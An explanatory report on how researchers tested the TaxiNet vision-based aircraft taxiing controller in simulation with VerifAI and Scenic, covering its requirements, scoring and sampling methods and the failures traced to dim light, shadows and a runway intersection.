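# Falsification and Retraining of TaxiNet, a Vision-Based Aircraft Taxiing Controller

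## The taxiing system and why it was tested

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centerline of a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a controller turns the estimate into steering. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested the system in a flight simulator for their 2020 paper, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. It stayed close enough to the centerline in only 55% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. After they retrained the network, the best version stayed close enough in 86% of runs and left the runway in 0.5%. The team, from Boeing, UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, calls TaxiNet a simple prototype that is not intended for deployment.

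Taxiing is the part of an aircraft's journey that happens on the ground. A pilot taxis by looking out and following a painted line, so an unmanned aircraft needs another way to detect the line. The line has a standard shape and color, but it isn't always easy to see. *Case Study*, an analysis of networks for this task by Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues, lists skid marks, poor lighting and bad weather among the things that obscure it.

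### What DARPA wanted and what Boeing supplied

The work was part of Assured Autonomy, a research programme announced in August 2017 by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense (DARPA 2017). The programme covered machines, such as driverless vehicles and drones, that contain a "learning-enabled component", a part whose behavior is learned from data.

Engineers usually establish the safety of critical software by following strict development standards and then testing the product against its requirements. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page gives reasons why this breaks down here: the standards grew up around systems with a human in control, they assume that a system stops changing once it is in service, and machine learning lacks the mathematics to guarantee correct behavior. (TaxiNet's network learns before it goes into use, so the worry about later change applies to it least.)

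*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a set of slides from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, describes the problem more concretely. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires developers to show that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. As part of the evidence, developers check that their tests exercise all of the code. This check shows very little about a neural network, because the network's behavior depends on its numerical weights and no line of code corresponds to a rule like "ignore shadows".

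DARPA's proposed remedy was "continual assurance", in which engineers make a provisional safety case at design time and software keeps checking and updating it while the machine operates. To test the research under realistic conditions, the programme had its tool builders work on real vehicles. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), Boeing led the evaluation on aircraft, and teams from Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and the NASA contractor SGT provided the assurance tools. Boeing ran the evaluation on a small test aircraft and in a simulation based on the commercial flight simulator X-Plane. The test problems were tracking the centerline and avoiding obstacles on the runway. For centerline tracking, Boeing also supplied the trained network and the main requirement, that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the line.

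### One image through the system

The camera sits on the right wing and faces forward, so its images show more of the runway when the aircraft starts to the left of the centerline than when it starts to the right, as *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) points out.

In the versions that Kadron and colleagues analyzed, each picture is 360 by 200 pixels in three colors, or 216,000 numbers. The perception network uses these to estimate two values. The cross-track error (CTE) is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centerline in meters, with a sign for left or right. The heading error (HE) is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centerline. A handwritten controller with no learned components converts the two estimates into a steering angle. The aircraft moves, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats.

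Fremont and colleagues do not publish the network's size or the controller's formula, but other papers give these details for related versions. Kadron and colleagues describe a 24-layer network supplied by their "industry partner". Five of the layers are convolutional (they scan the image for local patterns), and the last four are dense layers of 100, 50, 10 and 2 neurons. The final two neurons output the CTE and HE.

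In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) built a tiny network at Stanford so that verification software could analyze it quickly. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted the picture to 128 by 256 gray pixels, divided it into 128 square blocks, and kept only the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each block. This preserved the painted markings because they are bright. A network with 32 hidden neurons then estimated CTE and HE from the resulting image of 8 by 16 pixels.

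Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give a complete steering law and equations of motion for the Stanford version, so it is possible to follow one step with numbers. With p for CTE, θ for HE and φ for the steering angle, the law is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

and the aircraft then moves according to

new p = p + vΔt sin θ

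new θ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

where v is the speed (5 m/s), L the distance between the front and back wheels (5 m) and Δt the time step. Position is in meters and the angles in the steering law are in degrees. What follows is an illustration with Stanford's gains, which are not Boeing's, and with one second between images.

Suppose the aircraft is 2 m off the centerline and parallel to it, and the network estimates both values correctly. The controller computes φ = −0.74 × 2 − 0.44 × 0 = −1.48°, a slight turn toward the line. One second later, the aircraft is still 2 m away because it was rolling parallel to the line, but its heading has changed by 1.48°. From the second image, the controller computes φ = −1.48 + 0.65 = −0.83°, a gentler turn because the heading term now offsets part of the correction. By the end of that second, the aircraft is 1.87 m from the line.

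If something in the first picture makes the network estimate that the aircraft is 1 m from the centerline on the wrong side, the controller computes +0.74° and steers away from the centerline. The calculation is correct for that estimate, and the controller has no other information about the aircraft's position.

### Why accuracy on single images does not settle the matter

The same equations show how average error on a few thousand labeled images, the obvious test of a perception network, can be badly misleading when the network steers.

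Two networks with the same average error on single images can steer an aircraft very differently. Suppose the CTE estimate is wrong by exactly 2 m on every image and HE is always right. If the errors alternate between 2 m too far left and 2 m too far right, the steering corrections nearly cancel, and an aircraft that starts on the centerline stays within 20 cm of it. If the errors are all in the same direction, the controller drives the estimated offset to zero, so the aircraft settles 2 m from the centerline and stays outside Boeing's limit.

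Average error can also hide failures that cluster in one place. A network could be accurate over 1,900 m of a 2,000 m runway and useless over the remaining 100 m. Its average error would still look fine because the bad stretch accounts for only 5% of the pictures, but an aircraft moving at 5 m/s would spend 20 seconds there.

The system also runs in a feedback loop, so each mistake changes where the aircraft goes and therefore what the next picture contains. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, examines a training set of images from ordinary drives down a runway and notes that it would not cover an aircraft entering from the middle. An early error could likewise carry an aircraft into positions for which the network has had little or no training.

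The feedback can also help. He and Schumann compared two networks for the task. One had a small bias for negative CTE values, and the other made substantial errors at larger positive ones, yet both performed satisfactorily when they steered the simulated aircraft. He and Schumann attributed this to the controller's robustness. So a network's score on single images does not prove whether a run will succeed or fail.

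A stricter test of single images has the same limitation. Verification software can sometimes prove that small changes to an image's pixels barely change the network's output. Julian and colleagues object that such a proof concerns only one input and one output, and doesn't show how a sequence of small disturbances affects a moving aircraft.

TaxiNet was tested in closed-loop simulation, where the network's estimates steer the aircraft and so determine the next image. The result of each test depends on the aircraft's true path, which the simulator provides exactly. Falsification means searching through such tests for conditions under which the system violates a stated requirement. Each such set of conditions is called a counterexample. The search uses VerifAI, a software toolkit from Berkeley.

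In falsification, one genuine counterexample is enough to refute the claim that the system always meets its requirement, at least in the simulator. A search that finds no counterexamples does not prove the claim, because failures may lie between the points it tried. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) make this criticism of VerifAI in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, saying that it finds counterexamples but cannot provide guarantees. This limitation hardly mattered for TaxiNet in 2020, because the counterexamples were plentiful.

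### The blind handover

Boeing gave the Berkeley team the network without describing its training images, so the testers did not know in advance where the gaps were. If they had known, for example, that the training set contained no rain, finding a weakness in rain would have shown very little about how well the search method worked.

The team ran all of the experiments in this condition and drew their conclusions before Boeing told them the training settings. They then trained their own copy of TaxiNet at Berkeley and repeated the experiments, to check that small differences between the two sites' computing platforms had not produced the results. Fremont and colleagues report that the outcome was qualitatively the same, and every number and graph they publish comes from the second round.

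Two things follow. The 55% pass rate belongs to Berkeley's copy and not to the very network that Boeing delivered, and since the first-round figures are unpublished, a reader cannot check how close the two were. And the blinding protects the diagnosis better than it protects the numbers, because by the second round the team knew the training settings. That is probably a small worry for the headline rates, which come from randomly sampled conditions. (Two of the five authors worked at Boeing, so the blinding only ever applied to the Berkeley side.)

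*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up from the same group, still describes the network as a black box with nothing known about its training images. This description matches the first round of the 2020 work but not the second.

The 2020 comparisons treat Berkeley's copy as the original network. Fremont and colleagues compared it with three main replacements: a generic network retrained on randomly sampled conditions, a Halton network retrained on a more evenly spread sample, and a specialized network trained with extra images from known trouble spots.

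### One task, several names and networks

The system goes by at least three names. It appears as TaxiNet in Berkeley's papers and as Autonomous Centerline Tracking, or ACT, in several papers from NASA's Ames Research Center. Collins Aerospace describes its demonstration as based on the "Boeing Deep Taxi autonomy platform".

TaxiNet and ACT are probably the same Boeing project. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe Boeing's TaxiNet as a 24-layer network with five convolutional layers and dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons before the output. The ACT network in Kadron and colleagues' earlier study has the same layers. Păsăreanu and colleagues also cite that study as their own work on TaxiNet, and the two papers share a Boeing co-author.

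Deep Taxi is less closely linked to Boeing's own network. Cofer's slides label the same taxiing task "Boeing Challenge Problem 1.1", so the task and the supplier match. But Collins deliberately used networks trained badly, on pictures from only the morning or only the afternoon, because it wanted failures for its safety monitors to catch. Those networks' failures are not evidence of how well Boeing's worked.

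Descriptions of what the industrial partner supplied also differ. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, report the same image size but "of the order of 100 layers" and more than two million adjustable parameters. They do not name Boeing, though they worked at SGT's successor under the same DARPA programme. They also used several networks with the same architecture but different training data. He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, describe ACT as a plain feed-forward network with a different type of neuron from the one in Kadron and colleagues' account. Boeing most likely circulated more than one network over the years, but an imprecise description in one of the papers would also explain some of the differences.

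Stanford's tiny network was built separately for the same task, but *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for checking neural networks, also calls it TaxiNet. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses another network for its taxiing case study, built on the standard MobileNetV2 design, with images of 240 by 320 pixels.

| Work | Name used | Network | Limit on distance from the centerline |
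|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | TaxiNet | Berkeley-trained copy of Boeing's, size unpublished | 1.5 m |
| Torfah and colleagues | TaxiNet | Treated as a black box | 2.5 m, in an example requirement |
| Asaadi and colleagues | None | About 100 layers | 2 m |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | TaxiNet | 24 layers | 8 m |
| He and colleagues | ACT | Feed-forward, size unpublished | 30 to 50 feet (9 to 15 m) |
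| Julian and colleagues | None | 32 hidden neurons | 10 m |
| *SAVER* | TaxiNet | Stanford's small network | 1 m, after 100 m of taxiing |

Whether a run passes depends at least as much on the limit as on the network. A run that drifts 5 m from the centerline fails Boeing's 1.5 m requirement but counts as safe under the 8 m limit. He et al. found that, for a single system, almost no runs succeeded with a 30-foot limit, about half did at 40 feet, and all did at 50.

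## How test conditions are generated and scored

Each test of TaxiNet simulates 30 seconds of taxiing with a given starting position, weather and time of day. Fremont and colleagues ran more than 4,000 such tests on the original network, far too many to set up and judge by hand, so they used software to choose, run and score them.

### One test from start to finish

VerifAI chooses the conditions for each test and represents them as six numbers: a time, a cloud type, an amount of rain, two coordinates and a heading. For example, a test might start at 7:30 am under an overcast sky with no rain, with the aircraft 5 m left of the centerline, 900 m down the runway and pointing 10° to the right. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont et al., 2019) calls the set of all possible combinations an "abstract feature space". VerifAI searches for failures by picking points from this space and testing them.

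VerifAI sends the six numbers to X-Plane through a link that Fremont and colleagues built for the study. One part of the link runs in VerifAI and the other in X-Plane. On the X-Plane side, a plugin called X-Plane Connect can read and change "datarefs", the simulator's named values for things like the weather and the aircraft's position. The link also measures positions relative to the runway, so a tester can write "5 m left, 900 m along" without converting it to X-Plane's coordinates.

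X-Plane then sets up the scene and renders the first picture from the wing camera. TaxiNet steers, and X-Plane computes how the aircraft moves and renders the next picture. VerifAI does not intervene during the run.

After 30 seconds, the simulator's half of the link sends the results to VerifAI. There, the monitor compares the aircraft's true path with the requirement and computes the robustness score. VerifAI saves the six numbers and the score as one row of a table, then uses an algorithm called a sampler to pick the next test. Some samplers don't use the earlier scores, and others use them to move toward conditions that seem likely to cause a failure.

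Simulation is the slow part of testing, since 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each add up to 33 hours of taxiing. In *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) later extended the toolkit to run several copies of a simulator at once. With five copies of a driving simulator, they ran roughly three to five times as many tests in half an hour as with one.

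### Why the search varies weather and position instead of pixels

A tester could search the pixel values of the camera images directly instead of searching only six numbers. Researchers who study adversarial examples do something similar when they look for changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice but make a network's answer badly wrong.

Such a change may never happen to an aircraft, because thousands of pixels would have to shift by just the right small amounts in one image after another. That seems unlikely unless somebody tampered with the camera's output. An overcast morning, however, will certainly occur. Fremont and colleagues stress this difference, noting that a failure VerifAI finds by varying the time, the weather and the starting position could easily arise in the real world.

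In a simulated driving example from Dreossi and colleagues, a car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. VerifAI varied the positions of the objects, the color of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the car's neural network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. This failure is much easier to act on than a list of pixel changes, because an engineer can picture it, reproduce it, and collect more images of cones in front of orange objects.

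A failure in the simulator may not occur on a real runway if X-Plane draws conditions such as rain or shadows wrongly. The search also can't isolate the effect of anything the six numbers don't describe, such as dirt on the lens, so choosing the numbers requires judging what might matter. Fremont and colleagues initially included additional numbers for the position and appearance of a tire mark on the runway, but dropped them after experiments showed that the mark had a negligible effect.

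### The scenario program

VerifAI requires the possible values of each number and their probabilities. Fremont and colleagues specified these in Scenic, a probabilistic programming language. A Scenic program describes a scene but leaves some details to chance, so each run produces a different scene.

| Condition | Range | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm local time | Every time equally likely |
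| Rain | None, or 25% to 100% | No rain with probability 2/3; otherwise every amount in the range equally likely |
| Clouds | Six types, from clear to stormy | Without rain, all six equally likely; with rain, only the three compatible types |
| Sideways position | Up to 8 m left or right of the centerline | Every position equally likely |
| Distance along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m | Every distance equally likely |
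| Heading | Up to 30° left or right of the centerline's direction | Every heading equally likely |

X-Plane numbers its cloud types from 0 to 5. XPPython3's *XPLMWeather*, a guide for X-Plane plugin developers, lists them as clear, high cirrus, scattered, broken, overcast and stratus. The version of the program that Torfah and colleagues reprint allows rain only with broken, overcast or stratus clouds (types 3 to 5). Rain starts at 25% because X-Plane didn't seem to draw any below about that value.

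The six cloud types are not equally common, because rain occurs only with the three heavier types. Each type has a 1/9 chance of appearing without rain (2/3 × 1/6), and the three heavier types each have another 1/9 chance of appearing with rain (1/3 × 1/3). So two thirds of runs have broken, overcast or stratus clouds, and one in nine has a clear sky.

The 55% pass rate is specific to the mixture of conditions tested. At an airport with clear skies on most days, the same network could do noticeably better or worse.

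Fremont and colleagues chose the position ranges so that the aircraft always began on the runway, had enough time to reach the line, and stayed on the runway for the full 30 seconds if it tracked the line. Some starts are still demanding. At 5 m/s, the speed used in the Stanford equations, an aircraft pointing 30° away from the line moves sideways at 2.5 m/s until it turns. A run at that speed also covers only about 150 m, so the starting distance determines which short stretch of runway the test covers.

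### The two requirements

Fremont and colleagues wrote Boeing's 1.5 m requirement in Metric Temporal Logic (MTL), a notation for statements about what must be true and when:

□ (|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

The square means "at every moment from now on". (The paper prints CTE without the bars that mark an absolute value. Since CTE is negative on one side of the line, a literal reading would let the aircraft drift any distance to that side, which nobody can have intended.)

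This strict requirement doesn't suit the scenario program. When starting positions are spread evenly over 8 m on either side, 81% of them are more than 1.5 m from the line, and those runs would fail before the aircraft had moved. Fremont and colleagues therefore also used a 10-second requirement, under which the aircraft must come within 1.5 m of the line within 10 seconds and then stay there for the rest of the run:

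◇[0,10] □ (|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

The diamond means "at some moment", here between 0 and 10 seconds. All the headline pass rates, including the 55% and the 86%, are for the 10-second requirement. It is the more lenient of the two requirements for any single run, because a run that stays within 1.5 m throughout meets both, but it let the team test much harder starting conditions.

### Scoring a run

The robustness score is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not, and its size is the margin in meters. A simple pass or fail would treat an aircraft 1.6 m from the line the same as one that has left the runway.

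The score can also guide the search for failures. In *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) steered their search toward runs with lower robustness values and found violations more consistently than with uniform random sampling. A run that scores +0.1 passes, but its low score is a sign that a failure may be close by.

The score for the 10-second requirement follows from the standard rules for MTL, which replace "at every moment" with a minimum and "at some moment" with a maximum. Fremont and colleagues do not state this score explicitly.

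Start with a single moment s. The margin at that moment is 1.5 − |CTE(s)|, which is positive inside the limit and negative outside it. Next take the statement "within 1.5 m at every moment from t on". It is only as true as its worst moment, so its score is the smallest margin between t and the end of the run. Finally, the requirement lets the aircraft reach the line at any t in the first 10 seconds, so the score takes whichever t gives the best result:

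ρ = max over t in [0, 10] of ( min over s in [t, 30] of (1.5 − |CTE(s)|) )

Here are two invented runs, with one reading every 5 seconds to keep the arithmetic short, though a real monitor would use many more. In run A, the aircraft starts 6 m from the line and steers onto it. In run B, it starts close to the line and drifts away from it.

| Time (s) | A: distance from line (m) | A: margin | A: smallest margin from here on | B: distance from line (m) | B: margin | B: smallest margin from here on |
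|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | −4.5 | −4.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 | −1.3 | −1.3 | 0.5 | +1.0 | −2.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.7 | +0.8 | −2.5 |
| 15 | 0.6 | +0.9 | +0.6 | 1.3 | +0.2 | −2.5 |
| 20 | 0.9 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 2.6 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| 25 | 0.4 | +1.1 | +1.1 | 4.0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 30 | 0.3 | +1.2 | +1.2 | 3.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The score is the highest value of "smallest margin from here on" in the rows for 0, 5 and 10 seconds. Run A scores +0.4, so it passes with 40 cm to spare. Run B scores −2.5, so it fails, and at its worst the aircraft was 2.5 m beyond the limit. Under the strict requirement, run A would score −4.5 and fail because of where it started.

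In both runs the best value is in the 10-second row, and this is always so. A later t leaves fewer moments to go wrong, so the smallest margin can only rise or stay the same as t increases. The formula therefore reduces to

ρ = 1.5 − (greatest distance from the line between 10 and 30 seconds)

Nothing before the 10-second mark affects the score, so an aircraft could swing far off the line in the first few seconds and still get a perfect score if it returned to it in time.

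The score can't exceed +1.5, which means the plane followed the line perfectly, but a run that ends far out in the grass can score −30. Because the score depends only on the plane's farthest distance from the line, a brief excursion to 3 m scores the same −1.5 as 20 seconds spent 3 m away.

The sign of the score could confuse readers of the preprint. Fremont and colleagues first explain there that satisfied requirements have scores of zero or more, but then describe the score for the strict requirement as the greatest deviation beyond 1.5 m, which would make bad runs positive. In the published proceedings, they add that the score is the negation of that deviation, which agrees with the formula above. Torfah and colleagues later counted the borderline score of exactly zero as a pass.

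### Random and Halton sampling

Random sampling is the simplest way to choose tests. The computer follows the scenario program as written. It draws a time between 6 am and 6 pm, chooses whether it rains, draws a cloud type consistent with that choice, and then draws the aircraft's position and heading. It draws each test independently of the others.

Random sampling is a good way to measure how often the system fails, because the share of failures in the sample estimates the failure rate under the scenario program. With 4,000 runs, chance will rarely move a figure near 55% by more than about 1.5 percentage points. But random draws tend to bunch, so a test of only a few dozen runs may include several at some hours of the day and none at others.

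Halton sampling avoids the bunching by using a fixed sequence of points. IDAES's *Halton Sampling*, the documentation of an engineering toolkit, describes the method as deterministic, so the same settings always give the same tests. Each condition gets its own number base, and the bases have no common factor. VARS-TOOL's *varstool.sampling package* uses base 2 for the first condition and base 3 for the second. The example below uses base 2 for time of day and base 3 for distance along the runway.

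The time for test 6 comes from writing 6 in base 2, which is 110. Reversing the digits and putting them after a point gives 0.011, which in base 2 means 0/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The test starts 3/8 of the way from 6 am to 6 pm, at 10:30 am. The distance comes from writing 6 in base 3, which is 20. Reversing those digits gives 0.02, or 2/9, and two ninths of 2,000 m is 444 m.

| Test | Base 2, reversed | Time of day | Base 3, reversed | Distance along runway |
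|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 = 1/2 | 12:00 noon | 0.1 = 1/3 | 667 m |
| 2 | 0.01 = 1/4 | 9:00 am | 0.2 = 2/3 | 1,333 m |
| 3 | 0.11 = 3/4 | 3:00 pm | 0.01 = 1/9 | 222 m |
| 4 | 0.001 = 1/8 | 7:30 am | 0.11 = 4/9 | 889 m |
| 5 | 0.101 = 5/8 | 1:30 pm | 0.21 = 7/9 | 1,556 m |
| 6 | 0.011 = 3/8 | 10:30 am | 0.02 = 2/9 | 444 m |

Each new time falls into a gap left by the earlier ones. If you divide the day into four three-hour blocks, the first four tests put one time in each block. Four random draws would do that only about 9% of the time. Using different bases keeps the conditions from varying together. If time of day and starting position both used base 2, early times would always be paired with positions near the start of the runway, and the search would never test 7:30 am at the far end.

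Halton samples become less evenly spread as the number of conditions grows. IDAES limits its Halton tool to ten conditions, well above TaxiNet's six. Fremont and colleagues used Halton sampling when they wanted good coverage from few samples, and to choose the training images for the Halton network.

### Cross-entropy sampling

Random and Halton sampling keep testing easy conditions long after the aircraft has clearly handled them. Cross-entropy sampling uses the scores to run more of the tests in conditions where the system fails. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, describe it as repeating two steps: draw a batch of samples from the current distribution, then change the distribution so that the next batch is "better". In falsification, "better" means worse for the system under test.

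The change itself is simple counting. Keep the runs that failed, and make the new probability of each option equal to its share among them. (If too few runs fail, keep the few percent with the lowest scores instead. This is where a score does more than a plain pass or fail, since it can tell near misses from comfortable passes.)

Suppose the only condition is the time of day, in four blocks, and suppose a network fails 60% of the time between 6 and 9 am, 20% between noon and 3 pm, and 10% in the other two blocks. The sampler doesn't know these rates. It starts with 40 runs, 10 in each block, and on average 6, 1, 2 and 1 of them fail. That makes 10 failures, so the new probabilities are 60%, 10%, 20% and 10%. The next round repeats the process from there:

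| Round | 6–9 am | 9 am–noon | Noon–3 pm | 3–6 pm | Runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 60% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 42% |
| 3 | 86% | 2% | 10% | 2% | 54% |

By the third round, the sampler runs most of its tests on early mornings and finds failures twice as fast. The sampler is named for cross-entropy, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The counting rule picks the distribution closest, by this measure, to one that contains only failures.

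The last column of the table rises from 25% to 54% although the network hasn't changed, so the share of failures in a cross-entropy search does not measure the network's failure rate. Weighting each run by its original probability divided by its new one corrects for this. In round 2, a failure between 6 and 9 am then counts as 25/60 of a failure, and one between 9 am and noon as 25/10. The corrected total is again 25%. De Boer and colleagues use this correction to estimate the probability of very rare events. In their example, an event with odds of about 1 in 75,000, it cut the computing time by a factor of roughly 2,000. TaxiNet's failures were common enough to measure by random sampling.

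The other problem is that the search concentrates on the worst block and neglects the rest. Each round multiplies a block's probability by its failure rate (and rescales the total to 100%), so the search gradually stops finding the afternoon failures, which are real and might have a different cause. Practical versions often blend the old probabilities with the new ones to slow this down. A year after the TaxiNet study, Viswanadha and colleagues saw the same trade-off in seven simulated driving scenarios. Cross-entropy sampling found more counterexamples than Halton sampling, but they were less varied. They added a sampler to VerifAI that gives a bonus to conditions it has rarely tried, and it tested a wider range of conditions than cross-entropy sampling while finding only slightly fewer counterexamples.

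With six conditions instead of one, the tester must also choose how to divide up the space. Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos (2012), in *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method*, tried several ways, including cutting the whole space into cells. On their benchmark systems, cross-entropy sampling found violations faster and more consistently than the other methods they compared. But the number of cells grows quickly, and dividing each of the six conditions into five intervals makes 15,625 cells, several times the number of runs in the TaxiNet study.

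VerifAI divides each condition separately into equal "buckets". With six conditions and five buckets each, the sampler needs only 30 probabilities, but it can't represent combinations of conditions. If a network failed only on clear afternoons and cloudy mornings, the sampler would find failures at both times of day and under both kinds of sky, and it would keep testing clear mornings as often as cloudy ones.

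### How an outside sampler sets Scenic's parameters

Scenic was originally incompatible with cross-entropy sampling because a Scenic program defined one fixed distribution, while cross-entropy sampling changes the distribution as results come in. For the TaxiNet study, Fremont and colleagues extended the language so that a program can let an outside sampler choose some of its values.

A user can have VerifAI choose a value by making a small edit to the scenario program. The program draws the time of day with Range(6, 18), which picks a random number between 6 and 18. If the user writes VerifaiRange(6, 18) instead, one of VerifAI's samplers picks the number. According to Scenic's source code, the default is Halton sampling, and one more line in the program switches it to cross-entropy. The rest of the scene can stay random. For example, Fremont and colleagues suggest a driving scene in which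 Scenic draws the colors of two cars from a realistic distribution while VerifAI searches for the most troublesome distance between them.

When Scenic compiles the program, it collects the values the user left to the outside sampler. Before generating each scene, it passes the previous run's score to the sampler, which returns a full set of values. Scenic then treats those values as fixed and samples everything else as usual.

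Scenic programs can contain constraints, for example that two objects must not overlap. Scenic enforces them by discarding any scene that breaks one and drawing again. A rejected scene is not simulated, so it has no score to pass to a sampler that requires one. The current code reports a score of +1 by default, because a positive score leaves VerifAI's cross-entropy probabilities unchanged.

An engineer who suspects that the network performs poorly in dim light can also write a program that makes early mornings more likely, and the cross-entropy search will start from that distribution. This should find the failures sooner if she is right. If she is wrong, the scores will shift the search elsewhere, as long as she has left the other hours some probability.

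Such a search ends with a distribution that is itself a scenario program and mostly produces failures. Fremont and colleagues ran a search of about 1,200 tests on the generic network, and it settled on a few stretches of the runway. Engineers can draw new training images from a program like this without describing the failures by hand.

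## Which conditions made the aircraft leave the centerline, and why

In their first experiment, Fremont and colleagues ran the original network on more than 4,000 tests drawn at random from the scenario program. The aircraft met the 10-second requirement in 55% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

The margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points for the runway departure rate and 1.5 for the pass rate. About 1,800 runs failed, and the aircraft left the runway in about 360 of them. In the other four fifths of the failures, it stayed on the pavement but was more than 1.5 m from the centerline at some point after the first 10 seconds.

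### Why these rates are not the odds of failure at an airport

Like the pass rate, the departure rate depends on the scenario program's mix of conditions. The program makes the tests harsher than ordinary taxiing in some ways and gentler in others.

An aircraft that has just lined up on a runway would rarely be 8 m off the centerline or pointing 30° away from it, but the program makes these starting positions as likely as those with good alignment.

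The short tests, however, may understate the risk of a full-length trip. At Stanford's speed of 5 m/s, taxiing the length of a 2,000 m runway takes 400 seconds, more than 13 times as long as a test. The aircraft also has to cross the worst 150 m of the runway, where only 7.5% of the tests began, and most of those tests ended with the aircraft off the runway. So a network with a departure rate of 9.1% per test might leave the runway on most full-length trips.

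The rates are much better suited to comparing two networks on the same scenario program, because then both face the same mixture of conditions.

### Sorting the failures by condition

Fremont and colleagues used VerifAI's table of results to plot the robustness score against each condition in turn. VerifAI can also group similar failures automatically, but with only six conditions the team found it easy enough to look at the plots.

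Plotting one condition at a time works here because the scenario program draws the conditions independently, except for rain and cloud, which go together. Apart from chance variation, the runs at 7 am had the same mixture of weather, positions and headings as the runs at 11 am, so a difference in scores between those hours must come from the hour itself or something that changes with it, like the light. Records from a real airport would be harder to interpret. If fog formed there mostly in the early morning, for example, a plot by hour would mix the effect of fog with the effect of dim light.

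Time of day, cloud type and distance along the runway all had a large effect on how well the aircraft tracked the centerline. The team grouped the runs by half hour, about 170 in each, and plotted the median score. Almost every run in the late morning scored above zero, but in the early morning the aircraft consistently failed to track the line.

Fremont and colleagues attribute the early-morning failures to dim light. The cloud data support this explanation, since at 8 am the network did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky. But a low sun also changes the color of the light, and they report no test in which they brightened the early-morning images without changing anything else. Rain may also have affected the stratus results. The scenario program gave runs with stratus clouds a 50% chance of rain, and the team doesn't report results for rain separately.

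The team first tried a single artificial tire mark, which had a negligible effect. That result does not rule out problems from more extensive marks, and Torfah and colleagues later saw failures where a long region of skid marks covered the centerline.

### The runway intersection

TaxiNet performed about equally well along the whole runway, except when the aircraft started between roughly 1,350 and 1,500 m. There the median score dropped to around −30, which means the aircraft got 31.5 m away from the centerline. The score dropped there because another runway crosses the test runway at about 1,450 m, and in the simulator's images the crossing hides both the centerline and the edge markings.

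The range of starting positions from which the aircraft leaves the centerline begins about where the intersection's location would suggest. At 5 m/s, an aircraft that starts at 1,350 m reaches the middle of the intersection after 20 seconds, and because the camera faces forward, the gap in the markings dominates the image before then. An aircraft that starts well past 1,500 m never crosses the gap.

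The intersection accounts for roughly two fifths to four fifths of all departures. Starts between 1,350 and 1,500 m make up 7.5% of all runs, and their median of −30 means that at least half of them ended up far off the runway. These runs therefore contributed between 3.75 and 7.5 percentage points of the 9.1% departure rate. On a similar runway with no crossing, the same network would have had a departure rate of about 2% to 6%.

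The evidence that the aircraft tended to leave the centerline at the intersection is very strong, but the evidence for why is weaker because it comes from looking at the map and the images. The network may need visible markings and have produced meaningless estimates without them, or it may have mistaken something on the other runway for the centerline and the controller steered toward that. The robustness score can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures only how far the aircraft was from the centerline.

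Painting the missing lines across the intersection in the simulator and rerunning the failed tests would have checked this directly. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* describes this kind of test on a different taxiing network. Covering a misleading runway marking with a patch of runway color made a previously failed run succeed.

### The puzzle of the clear afternoons

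Surprisingly, the network did much better under a clear sky than under stratus clouds at 8 am, but much better under stratus clouds at 2 pm. Its clear-sky performance also rose and fell irregularly over the day.

This problem is easy to miss in a plot of all the runs, because only one run in nine has a clear sky. The team saw it by drawing a separate curve for each cloud type. However, the probabilities in the scenario program imply only about 19 clear-sky runs per half hour, and a median of 19 scores can fluctuate by chance, so some of the irregularity might have been noise at this point.

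Neither dim light nor too much brightness could explain the poor results between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky. The runway is bright and easy to see at that time, and the network did very well at noon, when the pictures are brightest.

Fremont and colleagues compared camera images from different times of day and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the view shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. The shadow is much fainter under clouds. They suspected that a strong shadow was causing errors in the network's estimates. This would explain why performance dropped after noon, and why clouds worsened it in the morning but improved it in the afternoon.

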